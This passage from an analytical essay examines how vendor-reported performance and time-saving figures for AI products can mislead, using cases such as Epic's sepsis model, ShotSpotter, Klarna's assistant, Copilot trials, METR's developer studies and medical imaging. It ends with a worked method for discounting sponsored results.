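Among 1,000 patients, 41 have sepsis and the model flags about 25 of them. It also flags 17% of the other 959, or about 163 people. Nurses would respond to 188 alerts to find 25 cases, so about seven in eight alerts would be false even though the model has an AUROC of 0.82.

A higher AUROC does not guarantee more accurate alerts. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUROC of the four (0.92), compared with 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University. But 26% of alerts were correct in Oregon and 20% at MetroHealth, because sepsis was more than three times as common among the Oregon patients.

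#### The patients left out

The second version's scores are unreliable for newly arrived patients who have no blood count yet, and Epic recommends ignoring those scores for the first hour. The researchers followed this advice and excluded patients who became septic within that hour without a blood count, since those patients had no usable score. At Michigan, this removed 30.1% of all septic patients.

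The model did not warn anyone about these patients in time, so a hospital could reasonably count them as missed. Michigan had 1,345 septic patients after the exclusion, which implies about 1,924 before it. Catching 60% of 1,345 means catching 807, which is 42% of 1,924. The last row of the table shows the same calculation for all four sites.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
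| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Patients with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic patients excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sensitivity, as set by the researchers | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity, counting excluded patients as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The exclusion is reasonable in a study of how well the model predicts, because no system could have given much warning of sepsis that began within an hour of arrival, and clinicians may have spotted many of these patients without help. But someone deciding how many nurses to keep on manual screening should include these patients, because somebody still needs to notice them. The exclusion does not affect the 13%, since the model raised no usable alert, true or false, for these patients.

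The researchers reported the exclusion rate at each site and warned hospitals about it. Without those rates, nobody could have calculated the 42%. A brochure that quoted only the 60% would have been accurate about the patients it covered, but readers could not have told from it that the figure excluded a third of the septic patients at one hospital.

### Counting patients or counting predictions

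The second version produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for a week gets several hundred. Most evaluations reduce these to one score per stay, usually the highest. But a nurse deals with alerts one at a time and wants to know whether each one means the patient is about to become septic.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did both calculations on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. With one score per stay, the AUROC was 0.86 and 14.5% of flagged stays involved sepsis, or about six false flags for every true one. When they instead checked, for each hour, whether a high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and 4% of alerts were right, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

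They argue that the usual method overstates the model's performance. For a septic patient, they took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, so an earlier false alarm did not count against the model. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those patients left within about five hours and had little time to set off a false alarm. In the stays that Kamran and colleagues studied, the patients without sepsis stayed much longer than it took the others to become septic, so the same method probably understated the model's performance. The Boston data differed because they included people who went home from the emergency department. The same method can therefore raise or lower the measured performance, depending on which patients are in the data.

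The fall from 0.86 to 0.62 is probably larger than most hospitals would see. Other teams that counted single predictions got AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.86 for sepsis within four hours at the four health systems, and 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours in the study by Dutta and colleagues. Tuttle and colleagues used the general version of the model, which nobody had adapted to their hospitals, and averaged a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay. Because 72% of the sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival, a model can raise its AUROC a lot by scoring new arrivals higher than patients who have been in hospital for days, but this doesn't raise an AUROC calculated separately for each hour.

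The low share of correct alerts is better supported. At the four health systems, only 2% to 4% of high scores preceded sepsis within four hours, so staff would have had to check between 24 and 69 alerts for each case. If sepsis at any later point in the stay counted, they would have had to check between four and eight. A vendor could quote "one in four" and a critic "one in 69" from the same paper, although those figures come from different hospitals as well as different time windows.

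Hospitals often try to reduce the burden of alerts by silencing repeats for some hours. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, and the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm in a patient who later becomes septic also silences the useful alert. At the four health systems, the same silence greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most were still wrong. A performance measure that counts each patient once shows neither result.

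### Three definitions of the same disease

Dutta and colleagues retrained the second version on records from Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, and ran it there silently for about five and a half months in 2024. They then scored the same predictions for 198,494 encounters against three definitions of sepsis. The first was the Adult Sepsis Event, which the CDC uses to count cases nationally. It requires both sustained antibiotic treatment and organ failure. The second was SEP-1, which Medicare uses to judge hospitals. It relies on signs of inflammation and organ failure. The third was Sepsis-3.

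| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC, all patients | AUROC, patients admitted through the emergency department | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 7% |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 11% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 6% |

The same scores give an AUROC of 0.85 or 0.94 depending on the definition of sepsis, and the number of patients with sepsis varies by a factor of two and a half. Sepsis-3 gives the best alerts, partly because it counts the most patients as septic, but it does not give the best AUROC. The last column uses cut-offs chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms. A vendor could choose SEP-1 for its AUROC or Sepsis-3 for its alerts, and could defend either choice, since SEP-1 is the official standard for American hospitals and Sepsis-3 is the usual standard in research.

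The choice of patients matters even more than the definition of sepsis. Two thirds of the encounters were emergency department visits that ended with the patient going home, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. The patients sent home make up 70% of all patients without sepsis, so 70% of the comparisons behind the AUROC of 0.89 are between a septic patient and someone well enough to leave. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, 0.80 among direct admissions, and 0.84 among patients admitted after an operation. Dutta and colleagues explain that septic patients are easier to identify in a group that ranges from barely ill to very ill than in one where everyone is fairly sick.

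Leaving out the patients who went home worsens some figures but raises the share of flagged patients who had sepsis. Sepsis was more common among patients admitted through the emergency department (10%), so at a suitable cut-off about 20% of those flagged had it, compared with 11% of all flagged patients.

The mix of patients may also explain some of the variation between the four health systems. The median encounter lasted about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, where the AUROC was highest, compared with about 22 hours at Michigan and 30 in Oregon. The sites with more short visits probably had more easy comparisons. The researchers offered other explanations, such as more complicated patients at the large teaching hospitals, and the data are not enough to separate the effects of these explanations.

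Dutta and colleagues also checked whether the model still worked before clinicians acted, and they conclude that it did under all three definitions. Their results support this when the action was a blood culture or antibiotics. But when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. Clinicians often order lactate first when they suspect sepsis, as they did in 47% of the septic stays that Kamran and colleagues examined. The second version is clearly better than the first in this respect, but it may still get some of its accuracy from patients whom clinicians already suspected of having sepsis.

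### A weaker figure and better care

A system may still be useful when an independent evaluation finds lower performance than its vendor reported. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers a sepsis alarm for children in two emergency departments of one American health system. The researchers used definitions that accounted for the cut-off and for when the alert appeared in practice, and found that the alarm performed substantially worse than the vendor had reported.

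After the departments introduced the alarm, which prompted staff to meet and discuss the child, the average time to the first antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a change of borderline statistical significance. Children received fluids about 17 minutes sooner. The share of septic children who died within 30 days fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), a difference that chance could explain.

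This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the departments may have helped. The share of visits with a sepsis diagnosis also rose, from 0.28% to 0.34%. If the alarm led staff to recognise milder cases, the death rate among septic children would fall even if no child did better. Still, the alarm is meant to speed up treatment. The vendor's figure was a poor guide to its accuracy at these hospitals, but a hospital that rejected it for falling short of that figure might have made a mistake, because accuracy was a poor guide to the benefit.

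### Tests written by the developer

In education, the test pupils sit at the end of a study has the same role as the definition of sepsis. Cheung and Slavin found that programmes show about twice the effect on tests made by the experimenters as on independent tests, which can happen without anyone cheating.

Suppose a company sells a fractions programme that spends half its time on number lines, which ordinary classes barely cover. The company writes a test with 20 questions on ordinary fractions and 20 on number lines. Pupils in the programme average 12 correct answers on ordinary fractions and 11 on number lines, a total of 23. Other pupils average 11 and 8, a total of 19, so the programme's advantage is four questions. On an independent test with 40 questions on ordinary fractions, pupils in the programme would average 24 and the others 22, an advantage of two. If scores on both tests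 have a standard deviation of eight questions, the effect size is 0.50 on the company's test and 0.25 on the independent one.

The larger figure is correct, because the pupils did learn more about number lines. A school that wants them to learn number lines should prefer the developer's test. But a school that bought the programme to raise its state examination results would get half the improvement it expected.

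An AI vendor is in a similar position when it trains a model to match one definition and then reports accuracy against that definition. Using the same definition for both does not always give a higher score. Mass General Brigham trained its copy of the sepsis model on Sepsis-3, but the model's AUROC was higher against SEP-1. The first version of Epic's model is the clearer parallel, because Epic trained and tested it on sepsis that clinicians had recognised and billed for.

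### When no complaint counts as a correct alert

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that detects gunfire in city streets and alerts the police. Its maker's best-known figure, 97% accuracy, comes from an analysis the company commissioned. The analysis counted an alert as correct unless the customer, normally a police force, reported an error.

The measured accuracy of a gunshot detection system can depend heavily on how unresolved alerts are counted. Suppose police respond to 1,000 alerts. They find a victim, a witness or a bullet casing after 100 of them, and report another 30 as errors after establishing that the sound was fireworks or a car. After the other 870, they find nothing that settles the matter. Accuracy is 97% if every alert not reported as an error counts as correct, but 10% if only confirmed shootings count.

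Official auditors used something close to the second rule. Chicago's Inspector General in 2021 and New York City's Comptroller in 2024 looked at what officers found when they responded to alerts. In both cities, only a small minority of alerts led police to confirm a shooting or find evidence of a gun crime.

The company replies that a lack of physical evidence does not mean that nobody fired a gun. This is a reasonable objection to reading the audits as a measure of accuracy, since people who fire guns tend to leave before the police arrive and revolvers do not eject casings. But the same objection applies to the 97% figure. An officer who finds nothing cannot tell a false alert from a real shot, so the officer has no error to report and the rule counts the alert as correct.

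The rule also raises the reported accuracy when officers keep poor records. If officers recognised 60 errors among the 1,000 alerts and reported all of them, the accuracy would be 94%. If they reported only half, because the form takes time and filing it has no effect, the accuracy would rise to 97% with no change in the microphones.

In the invented example, the true share of alerts caused by gunfire could be anywhere from 10% to 97%. To narrow that range, someone would have to investigate a random sample of the 870 unresolved cases, for example by checking nearby cameras. A police commander deciding whether to keep sending cars may not need to know the true share. The useful figure for that decision is how often officers find something they can act on. The auditors' counts are much closer to that figure than the company's are.

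## Claims of time and money saved

The hours an AI system saves can't be observed directly, unlike the bullet casings police can look for after a gunshot alert. A saving is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the system, and whoever reports it has to estimate what would have happened, which economists call the counterfactual. The reported saving depends heavily on that estimate. In the Colorado benefits trial, the gain over historical figures disappeared when the comparison was with a control group instead.

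The times also have to come from a clock or a log instead of staff impressions, and the quality of the work has to stay the same. A call centre, for example, can shorten its average call by hanging up before the caller's problem is solved. The calculation also has to subtract the time people spend checking and correcting the system's output. Suppose a clerk takes 10 minutes to write a letter. With an AI tool, the clerk spends 2 minutes giving instructions and 3 minutes checking the draft, and one draft in ten needs another 15 minutes of correction.

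Net saving = 10 − (2 + 3 + 0.1 × 15) = 3.5 minutes

A vendor who compares only the writing time would report a saving of 8 minutes. If one draft in three needed fixing, the tool would save nothing. A careless clerk would also appear to save more time, because mistakes the clerk misses take no time to correct and are left for the recipient of the letter to deal with. The 3.5 minutes saved are worth money only if the clerk writes more letters or the employer pays for fewer hours.

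### Klarna's 700 agents

In January 2024, Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, launched a customer-service assistant that runs on OpenAI's models. A month later, Klarna (2024) announced that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and had held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Klarna also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit in 2024. OpenAI, the vendor, advertised the same self-reported figures on its own website.

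Klarna's list did not show how the company had converted chats into agents, and the result varies widely with the assumptions used. If a full-time agent works 160 hours a month, 700 agents work 112,000 hours, or 2.9 minutes for each of the 2.3 million chats. If each chat instead took 11 minutes of an agent's undivided attention, the assistant would have been doing the work of about 2,600 agents. The figure of 700 makes sense if agents usually handled about four chats at once, or if the assistant got the shorter ones. It may well be a cautious estimate, but readers cannot tell what assumption produced it.

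The fall from 11 minutes to 2 is in customers' time, not staff time, and the two figures probably cover different kinds of questions. Suppose that before the launch two thirds of chats were simple and took 6 minutes, and the rest were complicated and took 21, for an average of 11. If the assistant takes over the simple chats and finishes them in 2 minutes, it saves 4 minutes on each, not 9. People with simple questions are also presumably easier to please, so an assistant that mostly handles them should get higher satisfaction scores than human agents do, and equal scores could mean that satisfaction fell on comparable questions.

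#### What Klarna reported later

Before it sold shares to the public in 2025, Klarna had to describe its business in a securities filing, where a false statement can lead to lawsuits. According to The Information, Klarna reported savings of $39 million for 2024 in the filing and said the assistant did the work of more than 800 staff. By Klarna's own measurement, the savings nearly matched the forecast of $40 million. The Information still thought the sum very small for a company whose executives had talked so much about saving money with AI.

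In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting human agents again. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) describes this as a reversal. Siemiatkowski conceded that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality", according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* (March, 2025) reports that he clarified the remarks later that month and that Klarna kept the assistant. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told the trade publication CX Dive (2025) that customers had complained that the assistant gave generic answers and could not handle more complicated questions.

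Klarna claimed in its quarterly report that month that customer satisfaction had held steady. This is compatible with what Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg, because if most chats are simple, service can get much worse for customers with complicated problems without changing average satisfaction much.

The report also claimed that customer-service costs per transaction had fallen by 40% in two years, from $0.32 to $0.19, according to CX Dive. The comparison starts in early 2023, about a year before the assistant went live, so some of the fall may have other causes. Klarna's workforce had also shrunk by about 39% since 2023.

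In May 2025 a Klarna spokesperson told CX Dive that the assistant handled two thirds of inquiries, had improved response times by 82% and had cut repeat issues by 25%. All three figures match the February 2024 announcement, where the fall from 11 minutes to 2 works out to 82%. Klarna may have measured again and got the same results, but it seems more likely that the company was still quoting figures from the assistant's first month.

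PYMNTS also reports that Klarna was still paying for "the few thousand human agents" at outside contractors. If 3,000 agents remained and the assistant did the work of 800, it was doing about a fifth of the work. With 2,000 agents, its share would be 29%. Either share is substantial, but much smaller than a reader would guess from "two thirds of chats".

#### Did costs fall?

In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, but he did not make clear what period the $60 million covered. If it is a yearly figure, savings had grown by about half since 2024. If it is the total since the launch, subtracting the $39 million for 2024 leaves $21 million for most of 2025, a slower rate than the year before.

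The accounts show what Klarna spent on "customer service and operations", which covers more than the assistant's work. The first-quarter 2025 figures come from CX Dive's report, and the later ones from Klarna's own tables (Klarna (2025) for the third quarter and Klarna (2026) for the most recent row).

| Quarter | Cost a year earlier | Cost | Change in cost | Growth in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
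| First quarter of 2025 | $57 million | $51 million | −11% | 15% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $44 million | $53 million | +20% | 26% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $51 million | $58 million | +14% | 27% |

(CX Dive gives $42 million and $50 million for the third quarter of 2025, which is nearly the same rise.)

The $60 million saving is compatible with rising costs, because it is relative to what a growing company would have spent without the assistant. In all three quarters, the cost grew more slowly than revenue. But revenue is only one measure of how much service a company has to provide. In the second quarter of 2026, customers bought 18% more through Klarna than a year earlier, and the number of active customers rose by 8%. The cost per dollar of purchases therefore fell by about 4%, while the cost per customer rose by about 5%. A company could report whichever figure looks better without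 misstating anything. Neither change is large enough to suggest that the assistant was still producing big new savings in its third year.

Klarna's announcement of those second-quarter results does not mention the assistant. The third-quarter highlights that Klarna (2026) published on 17 November cover measures such as payment volume, revenue and profit margin, but also give no savings figure for the assistant. The company may have left it out because it had better results to highlight.

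Klarna's experience may not have been unusual. According to Ivanova, an IBM survey found that only about one AI project in four delivered the return it had promised, and fewer still expanded beyond their first use. IBM sells consulting on AI projects, so it benefits if companies think they need help with them.

### Support agents with a comparison group

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. This let them compare agents who had the assistant with agents still waiting for it, a kind of comparison Klarna did not publish. The assistant suggested replies, and the agents decided whether to use them. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour on average.

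Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the most experienced and skilled ones gained a little speed and lost a little quality. That second result would probably have been left out of a press release, but a company with long-serving staff would need to know it. Doctors who are already good at finding polyps also gain little from AI.

Klarna's claim cannot be checked against the 15% gain, because an assistant that advises agents is a different product from one that replaces them. The study also covers a system from about 2020 and 2021, and current systems are far more capable. A saving stated as a number of agents is hard to interpret without the size of the workforce. At a company with 5,000 agents, a 15% gain could be described as "the work of 750 full-time agents", which sounds like a much bigger change than it is.

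### Civil servants' own estimates

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that works inside Word, Excel, Outlook and other office programs. The British government tried it with 20,000 civil servants in the last three months of 2024, and the Government Digital Service reported in 2025 that users had saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The figure comes from users' own estimates, with no control group. That is about 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, a difference most people would struggle to notice without timing their work.

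The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own 1,000-licence pilot over the same months and found no robust evidence that time savings were making the department more productive. Both reports can be right, because they measured different things. People can save time on emails and spend it on something that no one counts as output. The department collected little data on productivity, which was not a main aim of its evaluation, so its finding is weak evidence that there was no gain.

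The Copilot evaluation measured time saved in two ways. Users kept diaries of the time they thought they had saved, and the evaluators watched people do set tasks with and without Copilot. In the diaries, users reported saving time on data analysis. In the set tasks, people with Copilot analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately than people without it. They made PowerPoint slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse and needed correcting. They summarised reports faster and better. Only a few people did the set tasks, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain, but users can clearly report saving time on work that Copilot slows down.

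Both reports came from a deployer that was deciding whether to keep paying for the product, not from Microsoft. The less favorable one came from the department that checked its users' impressions against measured times. The method of measurement probably matters more here than who paid.

### Coding tools

Programmers are the workers for whom researchers have run the most revealing trials of AI and speed. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, sells the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. In 2023 researchers from GitHub, Microsoft and MIT published an experiment in which 95 freelance programmers had to write a simple web server in the language JavaScript. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others 161, a reduction of 56%. (Advertisers can choose how to express this. Someone who needs 56% less time produces 126% more per hour.)

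The experiment had a randomly chosen control group, timed the work and used an automatic test to check whether the server worked, so it meets most of the requirements for an efficiency claim. Its weakness is that the programmers wrote a small, common kind of program from scratch, and nobody had to maintain the code afterwards. The confidence interval was also wide, from 21% to 89%.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026), a review of 67 sources on AI in software development, reports this result alongside others. Google, which both builds and uses such tools, found in a randomised trial that its engineers were 21% faster with AI. McKinsey, which advises companies on adopting AI, reported that some tasks took half as long in its laboratory experiment.

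METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and does not sell coding tools, got the opposite result in 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers who maintain large open-source projects, collected 246 real tasks from those projects, and randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks with AI took 19% longer (interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

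The gap between 56% faster and 19% slower is weak evidence of sponsorship bias, because the studies differ in almost everything else. METR's developers knew their code extremely well and had strict standards to meet, so they had less to learn from AI and more to check. Farrag attributes the disagreement between such studies to the kind of task, the age of the code and the developer's experience, not to who paid, although the review warns that industry reports such as GitHub's studies of Copilot may suffer from sponsorship bias. An independent team would probably also have found a large gain on GitHub's task. A sponsor's influence would lie in choosing that task, much as the sponsor of a clinical trial may influence its result by choosing a weak comparator.

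These skilled people had no product to sell, yet their estimates of their own work differed from the measured result by about 40 percentage points. A survey of users can therefore give a vendor a flattering figure even if the vendor has no influence over the answers.

#### Why the newer trial failed

Both experiments tested tools that are now old. The assistants of 2023 mostly completed lines of code, whereas newer ones work through many steps on their own, including running tests and fixing errors. METR started a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial who took part again needed an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

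METR did not trust these numbers and thought the true speed-up was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Those were presumably the tasks on which AI helped most. METR decided to change the trial's design.

Independent checks of these claims are difficult because a trial needs people who will work without the tool, and such people become harder to find as the tool becomes more useful. Vendors' usage logs avoid this difficulty but have no control group.

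#### The people who check the code

A developer's time is also only part of the time a code change takes. Farrag cites records from more than 10,000 developers in which a 98% rise in the number of approved code changes came with a 91% rise in the time colleagues spent reviewing them. The companies delivered software no faster. A study that times only the developer who writes the code would miss the extra reviewing. The records cannot show that AI caused it, but they fit the example of the clerk's letter, except that here another person does the checking.

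Companies with a stake in AI sometimes publish results that are unfavorable to it. Google's 2024 survey of software teams linked a 25% increase in the use of AI to a 7.2% fall in the stability of the software they delivered. GitHub, by contrast, ran a trial with 202 developers and reported that code written with Copilot was 2% to 4% better on measures such as readability and reliability. Both findings could be true, because each piece of code can be easier to read while a larger volume of new code causes more failures.

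### Time in medical imaging

Medicine should offer better evidence, since hospitals record when a scan arrives and when a doctor reports on it. *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging* (Wenderott, Krups and colleagues, 2024) reviews 48 studies of AI in everyday clinical work, 34 of them on commercial products. Of the 33 studies that measured time, 22 reported that AI saved time, but the saving was statistically significant in only 13. Eight found no saving. In the other three, doctors used the AI after reading the scan as usual, so it was bound to add time.

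Wenderott and colleagues then pooled the 12 studies similar enough to combine. They expressed the results in standard deviations, where a negative number means that doctors were faster with AI.

| What the studies timed | Studies | Difference with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a CT scan | 4 | −0.60 | −2.02 to 0.82 |
| Performing a colonoscopy | 5 | −0.04 | −0.76 to 0.67 |
| Reporting on scans that the AI flagged for bleeding in the head | 3 | 0.03 | −0.50 to 0.56 |

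None of the three differences is statistically significant, but the intervals are so wide that they include both large savings and large losses, so the results do not rule out time savings from AI. The studies' results varied far more than chance would explain, and pooling them hides the reason.

The last row is the clearest example, because all three studies tested the same company's software, Aidoc. In an American study of more than 50,000 cases, the average report on a flagged scan was ready 11 minutes sooner with the software. Reports were delayed by 3 minutes at a Swiss hospital and by 13 minutes at an Australian one. The American and Swiss hospitals used the software to move urgent scans up the queue, whereas the Australian radiologists consulted it as an extra step after their normal reading. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 11-minute saving, but a hospital that used the software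 as the Australian one did would probably lose time.

Several of the largest savings were in waiting time, not in anyone's work. In one study, software that the researchers had developed themselves cut the median wait before a doctor interpreted a scan showing bleeding from 8 hours 32 minutes to 19 minutes. This could matter a great deal to the patient, but the software only changed the order of the queue, so the radiologists had as many scans to read as before. In another study, of Aidoc, the wait for flagged scans was about 4 minutes shorter, but doctors then took about 1.4 minutes longer to read them, although the increase in reading time could be due to chance.

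The most consistent results come from software that outlines organs and tumours for radiotherapy, which doctors otherwise do by hand. The software draws the outline first and a clinician corrects it. In three studies the time fell from 40 minutes to 28, from 27 to 15 and from 25 to about 12. Clinicians reported their own times in the first study, and the second does not explain how the times were measured. Still, people are much less likely to imagine a saving of 12 minutes on one task than a saving of 26 minutes spread over a day.

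#### Conflicts of interest

Nineteen of the 48 studies declared a relevant conflict of interest and six more had a potential one, just over half in total. Wenderott and colleagues suspect that these interests influenced the designs or the estimates, but they do not report whether the conflicted studies found larger savings than the others. No one seems to have made that comparison for efficiency claims yet, though it would be the closest equivalent to Oostrom's work on antidepressants.

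The studies were generally of poor quality, regardless of who funded them. Seventeen did not describe how they had obtained their times, and only two had registered a plan in advance. Wenderott and colleagues rated one of the 45 non-randomised studies as having a low risk of bias, and all three randomised trials as having a high risk. Weak methods make it easier for an author with a stake in the results to influence them, but they also make it hard to detect whether anyone did.

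#### The Swedish mammography trial

One large efficiency claim in imaging has held up in a trial without vendor funding. Swedish screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, software from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The Swedish Cancer Society, regional cancer centres and government research funds paid for the trial.

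Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the group without AI, a fall of 44%. They found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, and raised hardly any more false alarms. Final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 covered cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, which a hasty reading would be expected to miss. These were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that chance could explain. The trial therefore provides no evidence that the lighter workload did harm.

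The 44% reduction is in the number of readings, not in hours worked. Much of it follows from the trial's design, because replacing two readers with one for most women necessarily removes almost half of the readings. The trial tested whether this was safe. Its result applies to programmes that already use two readers, as many in Europe do. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there would be no second reading to remove by using the software in the same way.

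## How far to discount a reported figure

Few buyers have a trial like the Swedish one. A hospital or employer usually has to decide using the vendor's figure and perhaps a study or two of similar products. Ignoring the vendor's figure wastes information, but taking it at face value also seems unwise, because much of the evidence from medicine and education points to sponsorship bias.

### Dividing by a ratio

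The crudest method is to apply the ratios from drug trials and school programmes. Oostrom found that a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker was involved, and Wolf and colleagues found effects 1.7 times as large in developers' studies as in independent ones. Dividing a sponsored effect by 1.49 leaves 67% of it, and dividing by 1.7 leaves 59%. If software saves nurses 12 minutes a shift in a vendor's trial, the buyer would expect it to save about 8 minutes using the drug ratio or 7 using the education ratio.

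The 1.49 is imprecise. It compares a gap of 0.17 standard deviations with an average advantage of 0.35, but that average is already raised by sponsored results, which make up just under half the treatment arms in Oostrom's sample. If the average is about 0.44 for sponsored arms and about 0.27 for the others, only 61% of a sponsored effect is left after the discount. Other estimates imply smaller discounts. Comparing companies' trials only with university and government trials leaves 72%, and using the smaller gap in trials published after 2005 leaves about 83%. A buyer who wants a single number could reasonably keep two thirds of a sponsored effect, as long as it is clear that the evidence allows anything from a little over half to more than four fifths.

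Oostrom argues that doctors and regulators should discount sponsored results substantially, and roughly estimates that this would reduce psychiatric drug approvals by 10% and prescriptions by 8% to 18%. The estimate assumes that they don't already discount these results, but there is some evidence that doctors do. A purchasing committee can similarly discount a figure too far if a cautious colleague has already marked it down.

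These ratios apply to a difference between two groups, such as time taken with and without the software, where zero means the product has no effect. They make no sense for an accuracy percentage, which has no such zero point. If a vendor reports 90% accuracy, dividing by 1.49 gives 60%. If the vendor reports the same result as a 10% error rate, multiplying by 1.49 gives 15% errors, or 85% accuracy.

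The source of the bias also differs from that in drug trials, where much of the gap seems to come from selective publication. Selection can inflate trial results because chance moves them a lot compared with the size of the effect. A model that answers the same few hundred questions twice gets nearly the same score both times, so selection inflates its score less. Publishing the best of 27 equally good versions adds about two standard errors on average, or 5 points if the standard error is 2.5 points. That is worth knowing about but far less than a third of the score.

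Dividing the reported figure has faults even when the figure is a difference between groups. It never reduces a benefit to zero, although a sponsor can easily report a 3% saving for a product that saves no time. It discounts a study of 40 people by the same proportion as a study of 4,000, and it ignores anything else the buyer knows.

### Weighing the report against other evidence

A better method treats the reported figure as a sum of three parts:

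Reported figure = true effect + bias + noise

Noise is the effect of chance, and a decent study gives its size as a standard error. Bias is whatever the sponsor's interest added to the reported figure. The buyer cannot observe the bias, but can guess its size and say how uncertain the guess is. Subtracting the guess from the reported figure gives an adjusted figure, whose variance (the square of its standard deviation) is the variance of the noise plus the variance of the bias, if the two are unrelated.

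The buyer then combines the adjusted figure with earlier independent evidence. If the two estimates have variances a and b, and the buyer gives them weights w and 1 − w, the variance of the result is w²a + (1 − w)²b. This is smallest when w = b/(a + b), which weights each estimate in proportion to one over its variance, so the less certain estimate counts for less.

In an invented example, a vendor reports that its system cuts task time by 30%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The buyer expects studies of this kind to exaggerate the saving by 10 points, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The drug ratio implies about the same exaggeration for a reported saving of 30%. Independent studies of similar systems suggest a saving of 15%, also with a standard deviation of 8 points.

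Adjusted report = 30 − 10 = 20, with variance 3² + 8² = 73

Earlier evidence = 15, with variance 8² = 64

Estimate = (20/73 + 15/64) / (1/73 + 1/64) = 17.3

Standard deviation = √(1 / (1/73 + 1/64)) = 5.8

The buyer should therefore expect a saving of about 17%, with a 95% range from 6% to 29%. This estimate is little more than half of what the vendor reported, but the difference may not change the decision. If the system pays for itself at a saving of 10%, there is still about a 90% chance that it is worth buying.

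A larger study by the vendor would hardly help, because nearly all of the doubt about the vendor's figure is doubt about the bias. Even with infinitely many participants, and so a standard error of zero, the standard deviation of the buyer's estimate would fall only from 5.8 to 5.7. An unbiased independent study a quarter of the size of the vendor's original one, with a standard error of 6, would reduce it to 4.2. A vendor's study of 1,600 people reduces this buyer's uncertainty about as much as an independent study of 200.

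The result depends on what the buyer assumes about the bias:

| Expected exaggeration (points) | Standard deviation of that guess | Estimated saving | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 28.2% | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 19.4% | 2.8 |
| 5 | 8 | 19.7% | 5.8 |
| 10 | 8 | 17.3% | 5.8 |
| 10 | 16 | 16.0% | 7.2 |

The first row represents a buyer who trusts the vendor completely. For a buyer who is unsure about the bias, the exact guess at its size has little effect on the estimate, since halving the expected exaggeration raises it by only about 2 points.

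The first two columns are hard to fill in for AI because nobody has assembled a large set of AI products that both vendors and independent teams have tested under the same conditions. The numbers have to come partly from other fields and partly from judgement, and they should probably allow for wide uncertainty. Outside tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model came out well below the company's figures, while outside tests of the second version matched them, so a single vendor can be far off with one product and accurate with the next. A standard deviation of 8 around an expected exaggeration of 10 implies about a one in ten chance that the vendor has understated the benefit, which seems fair.

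The earlier evidence also has to be separate from the vendor's. If the "independent" 15% comes from a review full of other vendors' studies, that figure needs its own discount. Several studies by the same vendor are not much better than one, because they probably share the same bias.

### Seven self-reported scores on a science test

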